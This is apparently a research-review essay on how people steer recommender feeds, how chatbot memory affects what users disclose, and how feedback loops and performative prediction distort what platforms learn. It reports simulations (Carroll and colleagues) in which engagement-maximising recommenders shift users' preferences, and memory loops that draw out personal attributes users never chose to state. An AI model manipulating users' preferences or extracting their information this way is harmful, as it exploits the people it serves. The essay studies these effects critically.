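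In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked a larger group about particular platforms. Of 234 TikTok users, 53 percent said they rate content because they want to see more or less like it, as did 54 percent of 392 Netflix users. The researchers count this as strategic, but it is also the ordinary use of a rating button and doesn't require people to misstate their taste. Their other question, about what people do when they don't want to see certain content again, comes closer to measuring a change in behavior. On TikTok, 51 percent said they scroll past such content faster than they otherwise would or change how they interact with other content, compared with 31 percent on Netflix. The gap may reflect the platforms' design, since TikTok users decide every few seconds whether to keep watching.

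A few people gave misleading signals for reasons unrelated to their own recommendations. About 11 percent on TikTok and 7 percent on Netflix said they watch or like things they don't particularly enjoy, to be polite or to support the creator.

Peng and colleagues also put the same questions to "digital twins", language models that had each received one participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' answers reported more strategic behavior than the participants' did. For Netflix, 99.5 percent of the twins gave answers that described rating content strategically, and 94 percent gave answers that described skipping faster or changing other behavior. A designer who tested a recommender on simulated users like these would greatly overestimate how strategically real people behave.

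People may underreport how much they steer their recommendations, however. In the music experiment, participants who said they had not changed how they used the player still rated about 2 more songs after being told that likes mattered, and about 3 fewer after being told that listening time mattered. They may have forgotten, or adjusted without noticing. Either way, a survey that asks about deliberate steering will miss some of the ways that people's beliefs about the algorithm affect their behavior.

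### The same swipe for different reasons

A platform would struggle to separate steering from ordinary use, because people can steer with the same actions, such as clicking on a post. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people who used apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing posts and videos. Designers usually distinguish *explicit* feedback, such as marking a post "Not interested", from *implicit* feedback, such as clicking or lingering, which they assume people give without meaning to. Li and colleagues add a category, *intentional implicit* feedback, for when people click or linger because the system will take it as a signal.

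Twenty of the 34 said they ignored or swiped past posts to steer their recommendations, 19 started searches and 14 clicked on posts. Twelve stopped using an app or switched to another, one of them to let the recommendations "cool down". One interviewee talked loudly about topics of interest, hoping the phone was listening. Twenty-one used the "Not interested" button, so interviewees steered with the official controls as well as through their behavior.

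Still, most of the behavior the interviewees described was not steering. The researchers counted 198 pairings of a behavior with a purpose, counting each pairing at most once per person. In 105 of them the person did not intend to influence the feed, in 58 they meant to influence it through ordinary behavior, and in 35 they used an explicit control. These counts reflect what came up in conversation, so they don't measure what share of swipes on Douyin are deliberate. The interviewees were also active users, and 25 of them were aged 18 to 25.

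Their reasons were mostly practical. Twenty-three wanted more relevant recommendations, 18 wanted more variety and 11 wanted to remove ads or offensive material. Only two mentioned protecting their privacy. People who wanted variety relied mainly on ordinary behavior, especially searching for something new, while those who wanted to remove offensive content mostly used explicit controls. The model from Cen and colleagues doesn't account for the wish for variety because, as they acknowledge, it treats the enjoyment of each item separately. A listener who is tired of one kind of song may skip a good one without disliking it or planning far ahead.

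The apps sometimes inferred the wrong interests from people who weren't trying to influence their recommendations. One interviewee searched for exam centers and received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another finished one long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Experiences like these could teach people to steer their recommendations, because they see how a search or a finished video changes what appears next.

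### Does steering work?

People who skip videos to change their feeds believe that the algorithm responds to skipping, and on TikTok that belief is largely correct. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, an account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos, then went through 200 videos in TikTok's recommended feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers then made copies of the account with the same viewing history in the feed. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, usually within two seconds, and others marked videos on the topic as "Not interested".

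Both methods reduced the amount of the topic in the feed. The button usually worked better, but it is harder to find because users have to open the sharing menu or press and hold on a video. In a third round of 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic, and it took over many of their feeds again, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A user who had changed their mind might welcome it, but for someone trying to give up a habit, a period of ordinary viewing could undo weeks of careful skipping. However, the test lasted only a few hundred videos.

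TikTok tells users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app" (quoted by Kaplan and colleagues). In the model's terms, the company recommends being naive. Axios' *Clean your feed* (2026), a news article about taking control of social media, gives the opposite advice: "If you can't escape it, train it." When readers follow such advice, what they watch and skip becomes less direct evidence of what they enjoy.

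*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a review of research problems in recommendation, predicts that strategic behavior by users will be "relatively limited", if it exists at all. Researchers disagree about this partly because they define "strategic" differently. The review's examples are people who work against a system they distrust or answer its questions inaccurately to manipulate it. Cen and colleagues would also call someone strategic for honestly pressing "like" more often because likes affect recommendations, which by the review's standard is just giving feedback. The surveys suggest that steering in this broader sense is common, but the evidence for outright deception consists mostly of individual stories.

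To measure how much people deliberately steer their recommendations in daily use, a platform would have to change what some users believe about the algorithm without changing their recommendations, as in the music player study. Field experiments with other aims don't measure this. For example, Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that a bedtime reminder on a video app changed users' behavior, which in turn changed the algorithm, but the users may not have intended to influence it.

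Platforms could also let people say what they want, so that they have less need to steer recommendations through their behavior. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, Meta has been testing a feature on its social network Threads that accepts requests in plain language, such as "less celebrity gossip", and YouTube has been trying something similar. A listener could then play a guilty-pleasure song and separately ask for variety. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that this kind of two-way communication would reduce the incentive to manipulate. Some incentive may remain, because some people prefer a less explicit signal even when a clear one is available. One person Li and colleagues interviewed swiped past posts instead of pressing "Not interested" because she thought that if enough people pressed the button, a post might never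 reach those who needed it.

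## Do people behave differently toward a chatbot that remembers them?

Chatbot users can tell the system things directly, whereas listeners can influence a music app only through skips, ratings and searches. Many chatbots now save some of what users say for later conversations. The evidence that this memory changes how much people disclose is modest and mixed. People seem to tell a chatbot with memory slightly more as the days pass, but some feel less comfortable if it announces at the start that it will remember. People also adapt how they phrase requests, even to systems that remember nothing.

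### How a chatbot remembers

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so its memory depends on software that saves information about the user and adds it to the text the model receives later. These systems differ in how much of the saved information they give the model. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had software summarize each day's conversation and put the summaries in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, used a voice agent that searches past conversations at every turn and retrieves only the relevant fragments. ChatGPT has a tool called "bio" that stores, updates and deletes entries about the user, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which examined 2,050 of these entries from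 chat histories that users donated.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that fewer than 5 percent of 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates came from a direct user command. The system made the rest automatically, although OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers."

In Bayesian terms, a chatbot with memory uses what it concluded about a user in one conversation as its starting guess in the next, so a wrong guess can outlast the conversation that produced it. Users can see some of these guesses, for instance when the chatbot asks how their night shifts are going, and then have to decide whether to confirm them.

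### Five days of relationship advice

The strongest evidence on whether memory makes people more open comes from a randomized trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants completed five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships, on topics such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot started afresh each day, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a survey that all participants had filled in beforehand.

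Memory made no detectable difference to disclosure on the study's preregistered main measures, even though participants noticed the personalization. People with the memory chatbot did not report deeper conversations or more disclosure overall than the others. They also felt no closer to the chatbot and no more regret about sharing information. Participants described the conversations as more intimate as the week went on, including those whose chatbot remembered nothing. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

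Counts of personal disclosures in the messages showed a slightly different result. They rose by about 0.16 per session in the group without memory and by about 0.25 in the group with it. The extra rise is only 0.08 standard deviations per session, but the estimates imply that the gap between the groups grew from about 0.1 disclosures on the first day to 0.5 on the fifth. Averaged over the five days, the counts were 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed significance (p = .052). This analysis was exploratory, and the faster rise comes from one of many outcomes that the researchers tested without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it needs a replication.

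Unlike the control chatbot, the memory chatbot also had instructions on how to tailor its responses. It had these from the first day, before it had any earlier conversations to draw on. That day, its users reported being less ready to take the chatbot's advice than the control group did, so the wording of the instructions may also have affected people. The instructions are less likely to explain why the gap in disclosures grew, because they stayed the same while the summaries accumulated.

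### When the chatbot says it will remember

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, varied whether people believed a chatbot would remember them. They had 127 people talk to the chatbot twice, about a day apart. It introduced itself to some as a companion that would remember what they shared, and to others as a friendly stranger that would forget it. Each person answered questions about loneliness in one session and about hobbies in the other, in random order.

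Neither chatbot had anything to remember in the first session, so any difference must come from how each presented itself. People who began with the loneliness questions were less comfortable disclosing to the companion than to the stranger (5.20 versus 5.96 on a seven-point scale). People who began with hobbies and discussed loneliness the next day were only slightly less comfortable disclosing to the companion (5.87 versus 6.04), and that difference could have been chance. They also enjoyed the second conversation more with the companion than with the stranger. A harmless first conversation may have been enough to make people welcome the chatbot's memory.

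Discomfort did not clearly make people say less. People wrote an average of 71 words to the companion and 84 to the stranger, but the difference was not significant, and both groups rated themselves as about equally honest. One person said they kept some answers to the companion vague. Memory was also not the only difference between the introductions, since the stranger promised not to judge and the companion promised closeness.

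The study by Sumida and colleagues suggests that people are more open with a chatbot that remembers them, but it is much weaker evidence. In the study, 24 students had ten daily conversations with an agent. Those who felt more remembered in one session tended to feel more comfortable disclosing in the next. However, all the students used an agent with memory, and those who already felt familiar with it were more likely to feel remembered, so the growing relationship could explain both the feeling of being remembered and the comfort with disclosing.

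### The disclosure loop

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, propose a feedback loop that could increase disclosure without anyone deciding to be more open. In one of their examples, a user mentions changing shifts and the software records it. In a later session, the chatbot gives advice that assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which the software also records. Recommender systems can also create feedback loops by training on behavior they have shaped, but this loop needs only the stored notes, with no retraining.

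A language model simulated the 300 users in the main experiment. Each user had 24 attributes, such as age, occupation and health insurance, taken from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Each user brought the same 80 requests to a chatbot with memory and to one without. In both cases the software summarized every session, and a model then inferred the user's attributes from the summaries. Across four chatbot models, about 59 percent of the inferences were correct with memory and 53 percent without, after weighting to avoid counting overlapping attributes twice.

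The timing suggests that the chatbot's replies caused the difference. In the opening messages of later sessions, simulated users stated an attribute outright about equally often with and without memory (21.2 versus 20.5 percent of messages). After the chatbot replied, the rates fell to 18.5 percent with memory and 12.1 percent without.

Kaneko and colleagues tested whether mentions and disclosures reinforce each other by continuing the memory conversations for ten more sessions. During these sessions, another model deleted every mention of a random set of attributes from the chatbot's replies before the simulated user saw them. First-time disclosures of those attributes fell to 37 per 1,000, compared with 58 for the other attributes. The researchers also replayed single exchanges with and without a mention to measure its effect on the very next message. The full drop was 2.3 times what those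 immediate effects predicted. A mention therefore affects more than the next message, because the user's answer enters the record and leads to more mentions later.

A pilot with eight real people had similar results. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes, and each person then had 30 conversations about matters in their own life, with memory switching on or off every five sessions. For all eight people, the software correctly inferred more attributes for the first time while memory was on than while it was off. For seven, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

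None of this requires a change in the human policy, meaning how a person responds to a given situation. The same language model played the user whether or not the chatbot had memory, so the user's policy was fixed by design, and disclosure still rose because the chatbot created different situations. The real participants also reacted to mentions similarly in both conditions, confirming 11 percent of them with memory and 10 percent without, but the memory sessions contained about four times as many mentions (214 versus 54).

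The assistant can still go wrong if it misreads those reactions. The participants let 80 percent of mentions pass without confirming, correcting or refusing to discuss them. Suppose a chatbot mentions that a user works nights but is only 60 percent sure of it. If people let a correct remark pass 85 percent of the time and a wrong one 75 percent of the time, letting the remark pass should raise the estimate only to about 63 percent. If the software wrongly assumes that these rates are 95 percent and 5 percent, the estimate rises to 97 percent. In the simulations, wrong values that users left uncorrected often entered the record and reappeared in later inferences.

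Refusing to answer can also reveal information about a user. When Kaneko and colleagues stopped simulated users from stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the next inference tended toward "not covered", which exposed uninsured users but also mislabeled insured users who had refused.

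The most effective remedy was telling the chatbot not to state, assume or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced the share of correct inferences to about the level without memory. The replies remained just as helpful and kept most of their improved continuity with earlier conversations.

### Private zones

People also protect their privacy. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about chatbot memory, mainly ChatGPT's. The interviewees were generally happy for it to remember things that helped with their work, such as coding formats or how they liked documents written, but there was some information they did not want to share. For one person this included ID and bank card numbers, for another unpublished papers, and for others political views or a permanent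 home address.

Some users removed identifying details from text before pasting it in. One rejected memory altogether and wanted every task to be independent. Another started a completely new environment, less to protect private information than to stop the chatbot from returning to an outdated requirement.

These precautions depend on how people think the chatbot's memory works, and many interviewees were unsure or wrong about it. Several believed it lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, and one did not know whether there was a memory function. Someone who thinks closing the window erases everything has little reason to hold back, but expecting chats to train a public model may lead people to hold back too much. Withholding facts also does little to stop the chatbot from inferring them. One interviewee was certain the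 chatbot could work out his profession from his questions.

The interviews show what kinds of precautions people describe, but not how common these are or whether a chatbot's memory causes them. Someone might withhold a bank card number even from a chatbot that remembers nothing. All the interviewees were between 19 and 27, and most were students or graduates. Zhang and colleagues did not check the interviewees' accounts against their chats.

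### Opening up while holding back

The same person can share more with a chatbot that remembers them and still withhold some things, because people decide topic by topic. Someone who never types their address may still talk more freely about a difficult sister once the chatbot remembers who she is. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the talk about the sister would count as more disclosure, while an interviewer who asked about privacy would hear about the withheld address. The researchers sorted disclosures into opinions, experiences, feelings and facts, but did not measure how sensitive each one was.

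The two kinds of behavior may also differ in how deliberate they are. People decide to keep a topic private, and they remember that decision and can describe it in an interview. Confirming a detail that the chatbot has just mentioned takes a word or two in the middle of another task. This difference would explain why counted disclosures rose faster with memory even though people with the memory chatbot did not report disclosing more than the control group. It would also explain why participants in the pilot did not remember stating some of what the software inferred.

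People who strongly distrust a chatbot's memory would also probably have declined to join the trial. Everyone who took part had already answered a survey about their life that typically took 26 minutes, and then agreed to five days of conversations about relationships. A better test would randomly assign both whether a chatbot has memory and what people believe about it, then count sensitive and harmless disclosures separately.

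The main danger for an assistant is assuming that something isn't true of a user because they never mentioned it. A user who never mentions money problems may have none, or may have chosen not to discuss money with the assistant. Unlike the job applicants who described themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor, this user hasn't said anything false.

### Rewriting prompts to suit the model

People adapt to AI systems even when they know the systems remember nothing. For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people in December 2023 to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Each of the 1,893 participants in the analysis made at least ten attempts, with a bonus for the best results. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the more capable DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The instructions explained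 that the generator treated every prompt independently.

People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24 percent longer than people using DALL-E 2 did, and the gap widened over successive attempts. The DALL-E 3 group's images were also 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target. Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced about half of the improvement. The other half therefore came from how people had changed their prompts, although that estimate is less certain (p = .024). The DALL-E 3 group's prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so their advantage depended on the model.

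These people were learning how the generator responds, not trying to influence what it inferred about them. The assumption that people's behavior stays fixed still fails, so a developer who tested the new generator only on prompts written for the old one would have missed half of the gain.

A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge, which erased 58 percent of the gain. These users wanted an exact copy, but GPT-4 often added unwanted details or subtly changed the meaning of their prompts.

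Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that left the requested action implicit rose by 14.9 percentage points. They suggest that users have come to expect the system to work out what they mean. But the comparison does not follow the same people over time, so the rise may instead come from newcomers who write differently.

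*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. Individual users' messages became only 6 to 10 percent more complex, measured by sentence length. The change across all users was about three times as large, mainly because new users wrote differently from earlier ones. People who became heavy users differed from other users from the start.

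*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found similar stability in about 140,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. People kept bringing new tasks, but within about five conversations they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat contains unusually many expert users, and both teams had to identify its users by scrambled internet addresses, which is imprecise. Still, phrasing quickly became habitual in both datasets.

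The image experiment gave people a visible target and a reward for getting closer to it, so they could tell when a prompt had failed. A chatbot returns something plausible for almost any request, and Zhu and colleagues argue that users therefore have little reason to experiment. People's requests can change when they switch to a new model. The researchers found 246 people who had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and their first requests to GPT-4 differed from their last requests to GPT-3.5 much more than those last requests differed from one another. These people chose to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of tasks, so the new model may not be the only cause. A developer can probably treat a user's phrasing as stable for long stretches, but should check again whenever the model changes.

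## What happens to a recommender that learns from people who are steering it?

A recommender can end up with a distorted picture of its users even if none of them is steering it. It chooses what people see, people can click only on what they see, and the next version of the system learns from those clicks, which creates a feedback loop. Many people do steer, as Cen and colleagues found with their music player, so the clicks the system learns from also reflect people's guesses about how it will respond to each one.

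### A loop that needs no strategy

Suppose a video app starts with an even mix of comedies and documentaries. A viewer clicks on 60 percent of the comedies and 50 percent of the documentaries, and these rates never change. After every 100 videos, the app resets the mix to match each genre's share of the clicks.

In the first round, the viewer clicks on 30 comedies and 25 documentaries, so comedies make up about 55 percent of the next round. Comedies then get extra clicks because the app shows more of them, and the ratio of comedies to documentaries grows by a fifth each round. Comedies reach 71 percent of the feed after five rounds, 86 percent after ten and 97 percent after twenty, although the viewer likes them only slightly more. If the viewer liked both genres equally, nothing would correct a chance imbalance of 55 to 45.

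The fixed-human assumption holds throughout, so the error comes from how the app counts clicks. If the app divided each genre's clicks by the number of times it had shown that genre, it would get click rates of 60 and 50 percent in every round, and the mix would stay at about 55 to 45.

That correction doesn't help with people the system never sees. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models several platforms competing for the same users. Each user sometimes visits a favorite platform out of habit and otherwise chooses whichever predicts their tastes best. A platform that learns only from its own users fits them increasingly well but becomes less useful to everyone else, so it gets even less data about the people it serves badly. The researchers prove that when habit decides at least half of the visits, a platform can end up serving the whole population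 arbitrarily badly, even though a model exists that would serve everyone well. The proof uses a theoretical market, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers propose letting a platform learn from its rivals' predictions about the users it doesn't see.

### Where retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, created a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank thinks an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on the model in use, so the researchers write D(θ) for the data that people produce when the system uses a model with settings θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best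 model for the data it produces:

θ_stable = the θ that minimizes E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ_stable)

Here Z is one observation, such as a user and whether they clicked, and the loss measures how wrong the model was about it. Retraining a stable model on the data collected while it is in use returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same example applies to a recommender. Suppose half the users are comedy fans, who would click on a comedy 70 percent of the time if the app had no influence. The app displays the comedy more prominently when it predicts a click more confidently, and fans then click more often. Each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50 adds a quarter of a point to their click rate. The first model predicts 70 percent, and 75 percent of fans click. The retrained model predicts 75 percent, and 76.25 percent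 click. Each round removes three-quarters of the remaining gap, and retraining settles at about 76.7 percent, where the prediction matches the behavior.

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one available. If the other half of the users are the mirror image of the fans, the model with the smallest average squared error predicts that fans will click 90 percent of the time, when they actually click 80 percent of the time. The exaggeration makes people more predictable, which reduces the average error from 0.179 to 0.170. A system that searched for the lowest error could therefore lower its error by changing how its users behave.

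Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also assume that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used. This leaves out people who learn from experience, because someone who has used an app for a year may respond differently from a newcomer to the same recommendations.

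*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a model stable if the data it induces cannot show that another model would do better. Stability is therefore only weak evidence that a model is good. Once the video app shows only comedies, it collects no clicks on documentaries, so its data cannot show whether viewers would prefer them.

### What field experiments have found

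Early studies of these feedback loops were often simulations, and many found that feeds became narrower. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere, and that studies of real consumption have produced conflicting results. Recommendations can lead individuals to explore more while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Both happen if, for example, every listener discovers the same three new artists.

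A large experiment at Netflix suggests that better recommenders don't always push people toward the most popular titles. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied about 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test. The improvements increased total viewing and moved it away from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, though the most obscure titles barely gained.

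The researchers attribute this to how much data each title generates. When a recommender has only weak evidence about what someone would like, it tends to recommend hits, because hits have the most viewing data. A better algorithm needs less evidence to find the audience for a moderately popular film. An obscure film still has too little data, and few people would rank it first anyway.

All the researchers worked for Netflix. More importantly, the experiment compared two recommenders, so it shows the effect of improving the algorithm rather than the effect of the loop. Viewing can also spread across more titles overall while each subscriber watches a narrower range, if their narrower ranges differ.

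In Luo's bedtime-reminder experiment, a short-video platform boosted clips of celebrities urging people to sleep, shown between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent in the campaign week and total use by 2.18 percent, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo's explanation is that the algorithm had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign showed them more, they watched it, and the updated algorithm kept recommending related videos.

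In this case, the feedback loop had hidden a taste until an outside disturbance revealed it. The lasting increase could partly reflect new habits of staying up late, but those alone would not explain the change in the mix of videos, which Luo also examined using the platform's logs. The algorithm matched users' tastes more closely by keeping them awake, so they may not have been better off.

### Has the taste changed, or only the behavior?

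The comedy example assumed that the viewer's taste stayed the same, but a long run of comedies might also change it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a user's preferences at each moment, which determine how much they value any item, from the choice rule that turns those preferences into clicks. In this model, what the system shows can change the preferences. A system designed to maximize engagement over a long period can then increase it by moving people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy.

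The researchers tested this on simulated users, who gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see. One recommender maximized immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximize engagement over time. A third did the same but lost points for choosing items that users would not have valued under two other sets of preferences: their original ones, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

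| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on the measure that companies usually track. But its users' later choices had slightly negative value by the standards they had at the start. The penalty removed most of the problem and reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

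These figures show that an incentive can exist, not that real platforms act on it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed their simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing people's preferences, by making simulated users with certain tastes more predictable. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. People acquire tastes all the time, so not every shift is unwelcome, and a system that froze everyone's preferences would also serve them badly.

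Steering makes changes in taste harder to measure. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method of Carroll and colleagues infers them from clicks, using an assumed rule for how people choose. In their tests, the method still worked when the rule was moderately wrong. But if a listener started skipping songs they enjoy to steer the app, a model that assumes people always choose according to their current taste would infer that their taste had changed, when only their beliefs about the recommender had.

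### How skipping comedies can help everyone

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the music player study's researchers, examines how strategic users affect a platform. It describes a platform that recognizes only three types of viewer: those who watch only horror, those who watch only comedy, and those who watch everything. The platform gains one point for every click. The viewer gains a point for clicking on something they enjoy and loses one for clicking on something they don't.

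A viewer might enjoy eight of the ten horror films on offer and five of the ten comedies. If they simply click on whatever they enjoy, the platform soon records a click on a comedy. Its "horror only" model gives that click a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule permanently rules out that model. Clicks on horror films rule out "comedy only" in the same way. The platform is left with "watches everything" and recommends both genres equally. The viewer enjoys and clicks on about 65 of every 100 recommendations.

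A strategic viewer ignores all the comedies, including the five they like. The platform concludes that the viewer likes only horror and fills the feed with it. The viewer now clicks on about 80 of every 100 recommendations. Both sides gain 15 points, even though the platform's conclusion is false.

The viewer steers because the platform's model is too coarse to describe them. It has no category for people who like most horror and some comedy, so the viewer picks the available category that leads to the best feed. Cen and colleagues compare this to coordination, because the viewer anticipates how the algorithm will interpret their clicks and chooses those that work best for both viewer and platform. They prove that steering never lowers the platform's payoff if the two sides want exactly the same thing and the platform keeps its algorithm unchanged. Their proof assumes that viewers know exactly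 how the algorithm works. A viewer who misunderstands it could skip five good comedies without getting a better feed.

### Why the data mislead a platform that changes its algorithm

The false conclusion starts to matter when the platform uses the data for something else. Suppose it decides to show offensive films a tenth as often. The offensive films happen to be the eight horror films our viewer enjoys and the five comedies they dislike. The platform wants to predict how the change will affect clicks.

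According to the platform's records, the viewer likes horror and never clicks on comedy. If one recommendation in 100 is random, the platform will predict slightly fewer clicks than the current 80, because holding back most of the horror leaves a little more of the feed to comedies, which it expects the viewer to ignore. But the viewer will see that horror has become a poor choice and start clicking only on comedies. The platform will then switch them to "comedy only", and they will click on about 91 of every 100 recommendations because it now holds back the comedies they dislike. The platform's data could therefore lead it to reject a change that would have benefited everyone.

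Collecting more of the same data would not fix this, because the missing clicks on comedies depended on the old algorithm. A more flexible model of the viewer's behavior would not fix it either. Cen and colleagues prove that the prediction can be badly wrong even if the platform can represent almost any pattern of clicks and the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one. A tiny change to the algorithm can make a different pretense slightly more rewarding for the viewer, whose behavior then changes completely. The convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues may therefore not hold here, since it requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data. If viewers instead always clicked on what they enjoy, a sufficiently flexible model could predict the effect of a new algorithm to any desired accuracy.

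Improving the model can make things worse while the platform is learning from steered clicks. Suppose the platform adds a fourth type that fits the viewer's pretense better than "horror only" does, but the viewer dislikes the feed for that type. The old pretense now leads to that feed. To avoid it, the viewer has to behave even less naturally, perhaps by also skipping good horror films, and the platform loses clicks.

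A platform might respond by looking for signals that people don't think to control, such as how long they pause on a post. Cen and colleagues warn that users who find out will control their pauses too, and the platform will then have to look for another signal. They recommend removing the reason to steer. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by steering and also do well enough when they behave naturally. The second condition is needed because a feed that everyone hates, however they behave, would meet the first. Letting people choose between several feeds would help those whose wishes change with their mood, since they could pick a feed for the evening without having to behave consistently.

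### Exaggerating what sets you apart

The horror fan's pretense affected nobody else, because the platform already had its three types. If the platform instead learns from its users what each type looks like, one person's steering changes how it interprets another's. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) analyzes this case.

They divide a user's time on a platform into two parts. During the *cold start*, the platform knows little about the user and shows a variety of content to learn their tastes. It then bases its recommendations on what the user watched. In their main example, the platform has exactly the same goals as its users, but it wrongly assumes that they watch whatever they enjoy.

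The example has a majority group, a minority group, and three kinds of content. The majority always enjoys its favorite content, the minority usually enjoys a different kind, and both groups usually enjoy mainstream content. Users care twice as much about later recommendations as about the cold start. In the outcome the researchers describe, majority users watch what they like. Minority users watch everything aimed at their group, including videos they don't enjoy, and avoid all mainstream content.

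Minority users avoid mainstream videos because the majority watches them too. If a minority user watches one and happens not to have watched anything from their own group's category, the platform classifies them as a majority user and recommends content they dislike. Enjoying one mainstream video now isn't worth the risk to every later recommendation. Majority users face no such trade-off, so only minority users have to give up videos they would enjoy in order to be recognized.

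Minority users also make things harder for one another. The platform learns what the minority looks like from people who are exaggerating, so it is less likely to recognize a member who behaves naturally. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each minority member would do at least as well if the others stopped exaggerating. But no member can make the others stop by stopping alone.

The researchers surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found behavior that fits the model. Around 60 percent said they did something to influence their feeds. One respondent finished videos in the "correct" category even when they weren't interested in them, and skipped those in the "wrong" one. About 30 percent said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode, some because certain videos would otherwise clog their feeds. The survey also asked what people would watch if they wanted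 less make-up content. Most chose American football or weightlifting, and more than half of respondents explained choices like these by which content is traditionally for men or for women. People who steer by such associations will look more stereotypical than they are. The model's most troubling prediction is that minorities exaggerate more than others, but the survey does not show this.

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes, each with a drawback. A platform could assume that the minority is larger than its data suggest, so that it needs less evidence to recognize a member, but it would then misclassify more of the majority. It could promise to ignore whether people watch mainstream videos, in effect switching on a private mode automatically. Minority users could then enjoy those videos without being misclassified for it, but the platform would lose evidence that helps identify them,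 and its later recommendations might get worse. Or it could start new users on content that is widely enjoyed and also helps tell groups apart, but it may not have any, because content that everybody likes usually reveals little about who is watching.

### Steering other people's feeds

Users can also try to correct the system on someone else's behalf. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 people said they had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw. Their paper also models organized campaigns, such as readers on TikTok promoting books by marginalized authors.

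Many recommenders predict what you will like from what people with similar tastes liked. These systems find a few broad patterns in a large table of users and items, and ignore weak patterns as noise. The tastes of a small group may form a pattern so weak that the recommender ignores it.

A small example shows how a campaign can change this. Suppose 100 readers each like the same four popular books, nine other readers like only one niche book, and each like is recorded as a 1. The standard measure of a pattern's strength is its *singular value*, which in this simple case is the square root of the product of the number of readers and the number of books. That gives 20 for the popular books and 3 for the niche one. If the recommender keeps only patterns stronger than 5, it learns nothing about the nine readers and offers them popular books.

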